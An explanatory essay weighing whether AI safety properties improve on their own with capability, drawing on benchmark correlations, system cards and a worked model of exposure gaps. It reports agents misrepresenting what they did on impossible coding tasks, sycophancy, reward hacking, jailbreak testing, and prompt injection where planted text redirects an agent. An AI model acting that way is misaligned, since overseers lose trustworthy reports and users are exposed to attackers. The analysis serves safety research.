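# Is it worth working on safety problems that more capable AI would eventually solve?

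## Why would a safety problem be left for better models to solve?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text. These models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. For OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, who co-wrote the paper. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

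Newer models hallucinate less. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same test of knowledge and hallucination. The hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, was 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra. The remaining responses that were not correct were partial answers or admissions of ignorance. Astra also got more questions right, by four percentage points. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that, in its own tests, the default ChatGPT model made 52.5% fewer false claims than the previous version on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

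Suppose a research group is deciding whether to spend the next two years making models more truthful. If the next few releases will be more truthful anyway, it may do better to work on something else.

A safety property is a measurable feature of an AI system that lowers the chance of harm, such as truthfulness, resistance to manipulation or staying within instructions. Capability progress is the general improvement of AI systems through more computing power, more data, better training methods and longer reasoning before an answer. Scale is the computing power, data and model size that a developer uses to train a system, though people often use the word loosely for the capability progress that comes from increasing them. Direct work is research or engineering aimed at one safety property, such as designing a training method that rewards a model for admitting ignorance. If a company doubles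 its training data and then notices fewer falsehoods, that improvement is a by-product rather than the result of direct work.

### Scoring capability and safety

The most developed case for leaving such problems alone is *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The title refers to passing off general capability gains as safety progress. For example, a developer can train a larger model, see its truthfulness score rise, and advertise the result as a safety achievement without having done any work specifically on safety.

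Ren and colleagues also complained that researchers chose problems largely by intuition, and proposed using measurements instead. Intuition can support opposite conclusions about adversarial robustness, the ability of a system to withstand inputs designed to fool it. One could plausibly argue that the problem will go away because a superintelligent system would never fall for a trivial trick, or that intelligence won't solve it because optical illusions still fool people.

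They started with 26 chat models that anyone can download, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) to one called Falcon with 180 billion. They scored each model on twelve capability benchmarks, among them MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores spread wider. Then they ran principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. That combination is the first principal component, and it supplies a weight w for each benchmark. With B for the rescaled scores, the capability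 score of model i is

w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂.

For chat models, this single number captured 70.8% of the variation across all twelve benchmarks, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. The scores ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B and are meaningful only relative to one another. In the discussion under the companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one of the researchers said a plain average might have worked nearly as well, but preferred the component because it puts more weight on benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones.

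The second half of the method concerns safety. Ren and colleagues ran the same models on safety benchmarks, turned every score round where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated what they call the capabilities correlation: how closely the safety score rises with the capability score across the set of models. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. When there are no ties it is

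ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Identical orders give 100% and reversed orders give −100%.

How high is high? Ren and colleagues offer two yardsticks. Mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. Their own capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. They treat anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

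| Safety property | Benchmark | Capability correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Even-handed decisions across social groups | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Three sets of attacks | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
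| Absence of weapons knowledge | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions built around common misconceptions, and MT-Bench rates a model's replies in conversation by a standard meant to match human taste. A model's general capability largely predicts its rank on both. More capable models did slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with requests it should refuse. They were more sycophantic, meaning readier to repeat the answer the user seemed to want. They also scored worse on WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. That result is the least surprising, because a model that knows more in general also knows more about these attacks, and the researchers reversed the score so that knowledge counts against safety. When they replaced the capability score with the amount of computing power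 used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models, the results were similar, with correlations of 83.1% for TruthfulQA and 79.8% for MT-Bench. Around half of the safety benchmarks they tried were highly correlated with capability.

The choice of metric can make a safety problem look like one that better models will solve. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. One common measure of it, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the sum of two terms, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and accuracy times one minus accuracy. A model that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a weaker one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time.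 The first term is therefore zero for both, but the second is 0.0475 for the strong model and 0.24 for the weak one. Since lower scores are better, the strong model looks about five times better calibrated when it is only more accurate. A lab that tracked calibration this way would see it improve with every larger model, even if the models had not become any better at judging their own limits.

### The advice to work on something else

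Ren and colleagues draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton observed that computing power keeps getting cheaper, and that methods tuned to do well with a fixed amount of it keep losing to methods that can use more. Work on patching a weakness in current models may likewise become obsolete, since the next generation may not have the weakness. Ren and colleagues therefore advise researchers to work on flaws that will emerge or remain in future models and to "deemphasize issues likely to be resolved through model scaling". In a companion post, they write that safety researchers should focus on properties that do not correlate with general ability, and that the rest "can be left to capabilities researchers".

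There is a good economic argument for this, though they make only part of it. Customers want accurate answers, so developers already have a strong incentive to pay for accuracy. An extra safety researcher working on truthfulness adds a little to an enormous commercial effort, while one working on a property that gets worse as models improve may be one of the few people trying to preserve it.

The post also gives a reason based on scarce computing power. Companies may at some point hand most AI research to AI systems, and progress could then speed up sharply, which some call an intelligence explosion. Safety research would matter most during that period, but safety researchers might have only a small share of the computing power. Ren and colleagues do not want them to spend it on goals "roughly equivalent to maximizing intelligence". They also think researchers may have to agree on priorities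 quickly, so they want a measurement in place beforehand.

Ren and colleagues do not claim that capability makes AI safe. They say a more capable model can be more truthful and also more useful to someone planning an attack. They would still count direct work on a safety problem as a success if it produced a training technique that made a safety property improve automatically with scale, freeing researchers to move to the next problem. There is a hint of this in their data, where TruthfulQA scores climbed more steeply with capability among chat models than among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

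Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, goes further. He left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control, and he thinks current strategies will be enough. Ren and colleagues' correlations give little support to this judgement about the whole problem, because they cover separate properties and are negative for several of them.

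The correlations come from a 2024 study of open models far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and they do not show that scale caused the improvement. A commenter under the companion post pointed out that more capable models tend to come out later, when developers have more safety techniques to apply, which could also explain the correlations. One of the researchers agreed that the figures do not establish cause and called them a practical starting point.

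Hallucination shows why it matters whether an improvement comes from scale or from direct work. OpenAI compared its older model o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on a test of short factual questions. Wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 24% to 22%, so the newer model showed no more knowledge on this test. It declined to answer 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for o4-mini. OpenAI says models hallucinate because the usual training and tests reward a lucky guess over admitting ignorance. It adds that a small model can find it easier to know its limits than a larger one that knows a little about the subject. If that is right, some of the improvement that seems to come from scale comes from people changing what they reward, which is direct work.

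The correlations can also change as models improve. Ren and colleagues note that truthfulness seemed less tied to scale among weaker models than it did by 2024, and they expect the same shift with sycophancy. If that happens, one could leave more problems to better models. The evidence from 2024 and 2025 models is less clear. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the link with capability on a single benchmark can be strong or weak depending on the metric.

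### The reply about timing

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, published on the blog Windows on Theory in January 2025, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". He regards safety as one more AI capability, which will improve as developers put in more resources, and he expects them to spend more on it as AI moves into more critical uses. But he is concerned about timing, because AI moves fast, while the technical work takes time and markets and public institutions are slow to adapt. He compares AI to aviation, where everyone involved has a strong interest in safety. Commercial flying now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. Barak expected AI to reach "AGI level" in its technical capabilities within two to four years (AGI, or artificial general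 intelligence, means roughly a match for people at most intellectual work). He also thought AI safety was a harder problem than aviation safety, because an airline can count safe landings, while a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. In March 2026, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, he reported that more capable models had become better aligned on several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes, and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for AI to solve alignment for us".

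Like Barak, Ren and colleagues expect properties such as truthfulness to improve along with AI in general, and want people to keep working on resistance to attack. Ren and colleagues ask whether a problem will persist in future models, and would move researchers elsewhere if it won't. Barak asks whether the improvement will come before people rely on AI where a failure would do serious harm. If it doesn't, there will be an exposure gap, a period when such systems are in use without the protection they need. Even a problem that is sure to disappear may therefore be solved too late. Deciding between the two positions would require a timetable, which neither side provides. Ren and colleagues do not estimate when any safety property will be good enough, and Barak's evidence for how slowly safety improves comes from aeroplanes.

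## How can a fix that is sure to come still come too late?

Suppose an electricity company wants AI agents to run parts of its grid. Agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. In a test of difficult situations, today's agents give the company's engineers a false report 8% of the time. The safety staff could accept 0.1%. Each new generation of models is more truthful than the last, so the failure rate halves every eight months without anyone at the company working on it. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not a forecast.

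### Putting dates on the problem

Write f₀ for today's failure rate, r for the required level (the failure rate the company can accept) and h for the time the failure rate takes to halve. After t months the failure rate is

f(t) = f₀ × 2^(−t/h).

Six halvings would bring 8% down to 0.125%, which is not quite enough. The exact number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of f₀/r, in this case log₂ 80, or about 6.32. The default date is the date on which capability progress alone brings the failure rate down to the required level:

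T = h × log₂(f₀/r) = 8 × 6.32 ≈ 51 months.

But the company doesn't wait four years. Its competitors already use agents, and it hands over the controls in month 18. That is the deadline, D, the date on which systems that could do serious harm without the safety property come into use. By then the failure rate has fallen to 1.7%, a big improvement, but still 17 times the required level. The exposure gap is

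W = max(0, T − D) = 51 − 18 = 33 months.

If the deadline falls after the default date, the gap is zero.

While the gap lasts, suppose there is a 5% chance a year of a disaster, such as a false report that leads to a blackout lasting weeks. Call that yearly rate λ. The chance of at least one disaster during the gap is

1 − e^(−λW),

with W in years. The formula comes from multiplying together the chances of getting through each short stretch of time safely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses it for the danger of losing control of AI, and gives the example of a 1% monthly rate, which over a year adds up to a probability of about 11%. For the grid, 33 months at 5% a year gives 12.7%.

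About one time in eight, the disaster came before the agents became truthful enough, even though that happened exactly when the optimists expected and without anyone working on the problem. Faster capability progress would change the result by shortening h and bringing D forward. Real deadlines are also much harder to date than this one.

### What direct work changes

Direct work could help the company in two ways. First, researchers might find a training method that cuts today's failure rate from 8% to 4%, after which the rate would keep halving every eight months as before. That would move the default date eight months earlier, from month 51 to month 43, and cut the risk from 12.7% to 9.7%.

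Or they might double the speed of improvement, so that the failure rate halves every four months. The default date then moves to month 25, the gap shrinks to seven months and the risk falls to 3.0%. Faster improvement helps much more because it shortens the time each of the six halvings takes, while the one-off gain removes only one halving.

The two kinds of work also differ in urgency. A one-off halving saves the same eight months whether researchers achieve it in month 2 or month 30, as long as the gain lasts. A speed-up is worth less the later it starts. Delaying it by a year moves the default date from month 25 to month 31 and raises the risk from 3.0% to 5.4%.

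Doubling the speed could take a lot of computing power. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. He assumes that half of the usual safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, because the company also learns by studying the models it has in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power that goes to safety. If that share starts at 5%, doubling the speed of progress means raising it to 45%, and even using all of the company's computing power for safety would multiply the speed by only 2.74. Gan chose these values for illustration, but diminishing returns of some kind seem likely, and they mean that the more valuable kind of direct work also takes more resources.

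Gan's paper contains a calculation similar to the one for the grid. In his scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times more dangerous than a proposed safety limit allows. Meeting the limit would mean halving the danger about 5.84 times. Even if the company spent all its computing power on safety, each halving would take 2.94 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months. The scenario allows 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet the limit in time. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan derived his figure from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

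### When the required level keeps moving

A standard of 0.1% might not stay good enough. If the agents do well, the company will probably let them control more of the grid and have fewer engineers check their work, so each false report can do more damage. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. They write that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant when a person approves its work, but would be unacceptable working alone. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

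Stricter levels take a long time to reach. Making the required level ten times stricter adds 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months at the speed assumed for the grid. With a required level of 0.01%, the default date moves from month 51 to month 77 and the risk rises from 12.7% to 21.8%. Aviation improved far more slowly. Barak's figure of a hundredfold fall in deaths over 50 years works out to one halving every seven and a half years.

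The level can also go on tightening as the agents improve. If r halves every k months, the failure rate catches up with it after

T = log₂(f₀/r) / (1/h − 1/k) months,

where r is the level required today. For the grid, suppose the required level halves every 12 months. The failure rate goes through one and a half halvings a year and the required level through one, so the agents gain on the standard by half a halving a year. They have 6.3 halvings to make up, which takes about 12.6 years instead of about four.

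If the required level halves every eight months, as fast as the failure rate, the agents stay 80 times over it forever, even though they become more truthful every year. If it halves every six months, they fall further behind and are 160 times over it after two years. When the two speeds are close, a small change in either can move the default date by years. If the required level halves every 10 months instead of every 12, for example, the wait grows from 12.6 years to 21. Someone who has watched a safety score improve for years could therefore be right about the trend and still have little idea when the problem will be solved.

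These are the results with the deadline at month 18 and the chance of disaster at 5% a year throughout:

| Direct work | Gap, level fixed at 0.1% | Risk | Gap, level halves every year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 months | 12.7% | 134 months | 42.7% |
| Halves today's failure rate | 25 months | 9.7% | 110 months | 36.7% |
| Doubles the speed of improvement | 7 months | 3.0% | 20 months | 8.0% |

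If the safety standard keeps rising, a lasting increase in the speed of safety progress removes most of the risk, but a one-off improvement does not.

In the "four fake graphs" post on Windows on Theory, Barak argues that models are becoming better aligned, but too slowly for the rising stakes. In these terms, he is comparing two slopes, how fast models improve and how fast the required level tightens. He lists attacks on models, dishonesty and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task) as remaining problems, and says his technical research mainly aims to make the "alignment line" steeper. The table supports that aim. But he calls the graphs fake because he drew them from intuition, and he gives no numbers for either slope. His claim could mean that the required level is tightening a little more slowly than models improve, so the fix will take a decade,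 or that it is tightening faster, so the fix will never come.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more hopeful about the speed of improvement. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports large gains within six months of 2025 and says that simple, targeted changes to training achieved a lot. These gains didn't come from capability progress alone, which counts in favour of direct work. He also warns that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce, and that many of their methods will work less well when they can't.

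If he is right, the halving time may not stay constant. Suppose that in the grid example, with the level fixed at 0.1%, the halving time doubles to 16 months after the first two years. The default date then moves from month 51 to month 77, and extrapolating from the first two years would not predict the delay.

### When direct work is worth doing

Direct work can also aim at a complete fix. Its lead time, L, is the time from the start of the research until the fix works in the deployed systems. The fix removes

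T − max(L, D)

months of exposure, or none if that number is negative. For the grid, a fix that is ready by month 18 removes the whole gap. A fix that arrives in month 30, a year after the agents take over the controls, still cuts the risk from 12.7% to 4.9%. In month 48 it saves only about one percentage point, and after month 51 it saves nothing, because better models have already solved the problem.

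Direct work is therefore worthwhile only if three conditions hold. The default date must fall after the deadline, or there is no gap to close. The work must finish before the default date. And the harm possible in the gap must be serious enough to justify the effort, which is easiest to show when the harm is irreversible.

The first condition fails if the deadline in the grid example moves to month 60, say because regulators forbid the company to hand over the controls before then. Better models reach the required level in month 51, nine months before anyone relies on them. A research team that halves today's failure rate brings that date forward to month 43, but the agents still don't control anything until month 60. The work doesn't reduce the risk, which was already zero, so in this case Ren and colleagues' advice to work on something else is right.

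The advice also holds up fairly well when mistakes are cheap to repair. If a chatbot recommends the wrong size of shoes and the shop gives refunds, a 33-month gap costs the shop 33 months of refunds. The shop can compare that with the researchers' salaries and may well decide to wait. If the harm is permanent, the better models that arrive in month 51 can't undo it. Gan counts only one kind of catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

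Uncertainty gives direct work some value even when there seems to be no gap. Suppose the deadline is still month 60, but the halving time is equally likely to be 8 or 12 months. If it is 8, there is no gap. If it is 12, the default date is month 76, and the 16 months of exposure carry a 6.4% risk. The average risk is 3.2%, but a planner who trusted the optimistic figure would put it at zero. The gap can grow without limit as the halving time increases but can't fall below zero, so a short halving time can't offset the risk from a long one.

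The model simplifies by treating the danger as 5% a year until the agents reach the required level, and as zero after that. More likely, the danger falls as the failure rate falls. If the danger is 5% a year when the agents take over in month 18 and then drops in proportion to their false reports, the total risk during the gap is 4.4% rather than 12.7%, which makes waiting look much safer. But direct work that halves today's failure rate would then cut the risk by more than half, to 2.1%, because it makes the gap shorter and every month of it less dangerous.

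The danger could also grow as agents become able to do more damage, as it does in Gan's scenario. There, capability rises over 18 months from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all thinking tasks, and three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. If real danger were distributed like that, a research group could get through most of an exposure gap without trouble and wrongly conclude that waiting had been safe.

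### The safety tax

Some researchers express the same problem as a cost instead of a date. They call the extra investment needed to keep a dangerous technology safe a "safety tax". Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, measures it as the ratio of safety spending to capability spending, so a developer who spends a tenth as much on safety as on capability pays a tax of 10%. He lets the necessary tax change as the technology becomes more powerful.

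Once people solve a "once-and-done" problem, the solution continues to take little effort to apply. For example, builders who learn to use fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings too. Computer security is an "ongoing" problem, because every advance in the underlying systems opens up new ways to break in. In the grid example, truthfulness is a once-and-done problem if the required level stays at 0.1%, and an ongoing one if the level tightens every year. Cotton-Barratt thinks most problems are a mixture, with a large part that people solve once and a smaller part that needs continuing work.

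He also notes that safety is a matter of degree, so the tax depends on how much risk people will tolerate. For a well-understood problem, a stricter standard may raise the tax only a little. With AI, he thinks the tax could vary widely between standards, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A developer could meet a lax standard with a small tax and have no good estimate of the tax for a strict one.

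The usual objection is that a developer that pays a high safety tax will lose customers to one that doesn't. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that developers needn't pay it on everything. If one action in a thousand could cause a catastrophe, spending a hundred times as much on that action adds only about 10% to the total cost. The electricity company could use slow, heavily checked agents to operate high-voltage switches and ordinary ones to draft maintenance notes. Agents that meet the strict level would then operate the switches long before month 51. This works only if the company can tell in advance which actions are dangerous, and Gooen accepts that the approach would fail if the danger were spread widely across tasks.

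Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for AI to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI is somewhat or clearly better than the best people at most intellectual work but not yet far beyond them. He thinks systems roughly as clever as people would find it hard to cause an existential catastrophe (one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future). They would struggle to build a power base, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because such a laboratory needs enormous computing power. Much stronger systems would be more dangerous if they went wrong, but by then, he argues, earlier AI would have worked out much of the theory of supervising systems cleverer than people. The danger would also be better known, so developers could more easily agree to put resources into safety.

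Before the fix arrives, AI may automate research into stronger models faster than it automates safety research. Progress in making models stronger is easier to measure than progress in making them safer, and AI learns more readily from a clear score.

Cotton-Barratt therefore expects much of the fix to come from AI itself, but only after the most dangerous period. That is an exposure gap, measured in levels of capability instead of months. He still thinks safety work on earlier systems should continue, because they bring the first appreciable risk and nobody can deal with it afterwards. He wants more work aimed at the middle period, including political groundwork for agreements to accept a high safety tax, and faster progress on AI applications that would help people get through it. He says he isn't very confident of this picture. His argument about early systems also depends heavily on their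 lack of independent power, and a company could give a moderately capable agent some of that power by putting it in control of a power grid.

The best time to start depends on whether the results last. In Gan's scenario the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nobody slows down, a figure from the AI Futures Project, though he notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of only 5 to 10%. He then supposes that the company pauses work on stronger models for a year and moves that computing power into safety research. If the pause comes at the outset, the chance falls to 15%, and no later pause does better, because early knowledge protects against all the danger still to come.

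Waiting is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn at the start is no longer useful by then. In that case, the best time to start is after nine months, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting at once. The comparison favours early work because starting at once adds only three percentage points of risk even in this case.

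Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found a similar pattern without a pause. The company takes the extra computing power from its customers and puts more of it into safety early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting estimate. Older economic models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner lead to the opposite advice, to spend more on safety later, as society grows richer. Part of the difference is that Gan assumes safety research depends on the share of computing power it gets, not the amount. If the amount mattered instead, a company whose computing power doubles every six months could do four times as much safety research with the same share by waiting a year.

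## How fast have safety properties improved as models became more capable?

The electricity company example assumed that the agents' false reports halved every eight months. Real rates have to come from tests run on successive models. Many of the public test results are in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's safety tests. A system card usually gives scores for the new model and its predecessor on the same test. Those scores and the two models' release dates give a rough halving time.

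### Factual errors

OpenAI released o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in April 2025, and its successor gpt-5-thinking in August. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grading model with web access checked both models' answers to prompts like those that ChatGPT users send. People who checked the same claims independently agreed with the grader 75% of the time. According to OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 22.0% of o3's answers contained at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's. The share of answers with a major error therefore halved 2.2 times in less than four months, or about once every seven weeks.

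Progress was much slower over the next two releases. According to figures from a later OpenAI system card, reported by the AI news site AIGazine, the share of answers with a major error rose from 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, four months after GPT-5, so the error rate fell by about a fifth in that time, a pace that would take a year to halve it. Extending the trend from o3 to GPT-5 would have predicted about 1.3% for GPT-5.2, less than a quarter of the real figure.

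Some of the big gain in August came from better use of the web, which OpenAI trained for. OpenAI also trained the models to make things up less often when they can't look things up, and on open-ended questions gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 with or without browsing. The gain was small on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without web access, wrong answers fell from 46% to 40% and right answers rose from 54% to 55%. An addendum to the system card reports that wrong answers rose from 49% to 52% between the August and October versions of GPT-5, so there was no measured improvement, though the rise may be noise.

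The hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis measures also stayed high before improving sharply. AIGazine put GPT-5.4 at about 89%, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol was no better at 92%. The rate fell to 51% only with GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's own figures for Sol and Astra, as The Next Web (2026) reported them, are 12.2% and 4.2%. The two sets of figures differ because they use different questions and calculate the percentage from different totals.

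OpenAI marks its scores "lower is better" but doesn't say how low would be good enough. If we use the 0.1% from the grid example as a yardstick, Astra would need another 5.4 halvings to reach it from 4.2%, and nine from 51%.

The company's real worry was agents that misreport their work, and OpenAI has measured something similar. It gave models coding tasks they couldn't finish, for example because hardware was missing, and counted how often they misrepresented what they had done. The rate was 47% for o3 and 17% for gpt-5-thinking. On tasks that required a web tool OpenAI had disabled, the rate was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on similar impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. A year later, on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol still misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Because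 OpenAI picked hard cases, these rates are higher than users would see. But 17% is still far above 0.1%, and the rates fell fastest where OpenAI had worked on the problem directly.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy got worse before it got better. In spring 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model, and had to withdraw the update because it made the model too sycophantic. To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, the company scored how sycophantic the model's responses were in conversations like those on ChatGPT, and used the score as a reward signal in training.

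On a fixed set of test conversations, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, gpt-5-main, the quicker GPT-5 model, scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, which still leaves between a quarter and a third of the earlier amount. OpenAI hasn't linked these scores to any harm, so it is hard to say how low they would need to be.

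These results can be used to check a forecast in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. Resistance to sycophancy fell with capability in the paper's 2024 sample, but Ren and colleagues called it "a reasonable prediction" that resistance would come to rise with capability in future models such as GPT-5, as had happened with truthfulness.

GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4o and much less sycophantic, so the direction of the forecast was right for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's results are similar. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model did best of all the Claude models tested on nearly every measure of honesty. The measures included resisting pressure from users.

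The forecast was about capability, though, and OpenAI reached its result by training against a sycophancy score. A commenter under the post had predicted that if developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their newer models, the benchmarks for it will begin to correlate positively with capability, even though capability did not remove the knowledge. The same applies to sycophancy. The GPT-5 scores are weak evidence that capability helps, since the reasoning model did better than the quicker one, 0.040 against 0.052, but that difference is small beside the fall from 0.145. Settling the question would require repeating Ren and colleagues' analysis on recent models whose developers had not trained against sycophancy, and there may be few of those left.

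### Resistance to manipulation

In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) tested whether bigger models are harder to fool, separating the effect of size from the effect of safety training. They used Pythia, a family of open models with similar designs and the same training data that differ mainly in size. They trained each model on simple classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email or saying which of two words is longer, then ran automated attacks that altered the text to make the model give the wrong label. They chose these tasks because the right answers are not in dispute.

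Bigger models were more resistant on average, but the effect was weak. Chance differences in training could affect resistance more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than making it ten times bigger. On the spam task, resistance hardly changed between 100 million and one billion parameters.

The results changed when the researchers added adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a model, added the successful attacks to its training data with the correct labels, and trained it again. Resistance improved at every size, and the larger models learned faster and ended up harder to fool. They also needed more computing in each round, so a smaller model given the same total budget might have become as resistant.

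In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, the same team (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested more tasks and a second, more modern family of models. Larger models were much harder to fool on one task, judging whether film reviews were positive. The attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest, with 12 billion parameters, less than 20% of the time. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. Five rounds of adversarial training, by contrast, cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size.

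They also found that if attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker came out ahead at every model size tested. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually win with large enough models. But no model size held up reliably against one kind of attack that differed from those in training. A model that is safe against this year's attacks may therefore not be safe against next year's. In terms of the grid example, the required level keeps tightening because attackers can add computing power too.

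Evidence from leading commercial systems fits this. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's testers looked for a jailbreak that would work across a range of requests for help with biological weapons. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the older system and more than seven hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. If that were a steady trend, the effort required would double every five weeks. But the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the testers defeated both systems, as they had every other system they had tested.

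The institute also compared the capability of many models with their resistance to attack. Capability explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance, and spending more money and effort on defences made a much bigger difference. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, recalled that people used to think a smarter model would recognise an attacker's intent and refuse. He had not seen evidence that this was the main cause of improvement. He also reported uneven progress. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological weapons but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among the newest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

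Leading models of the same period differ widely in how hard they are to attack, which suggests that capability alone does not determine safety. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models under identical conditions and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything FAR.AI tried, up to an estimated cost of $14,000. Late in 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on nearly all general capability benchmarks but trailed other leading systems in safety, while Anthropic's slightly less capable Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first for safety.

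The largest recent gain, in resistance to prompt injection, also came from targeted training. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in something an AI agent will read, such as a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra failed to resist 0.21% of the company's own automated attacks, compared with 3.77% for Sol. The failure rate therefore halved more than four times in a single release. OpenAI attributes the improvement to more adversarial training, in which an automated attacker supplies the examples. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, tried 1,810 attacks of its own on both models. When it allowed 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with Astra and 27.0% of the time with Sol.

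A failure rate of 0.21% needs to fall by only about half to reach the grid company's 0.1%. But an attacker can try again, and at 0.21% the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 19%. For this property, a required level per attempt means little without a limit on the number of attempts.

Progress here has also reversed at times. Developers who build products on a model can give it instructions that are supposed to take priority over the user's. OpenAI found that gpt-5-main was worse than GPT-4o at putting the developer's instructions first, and promised a fix.

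### Staying within authorised scope

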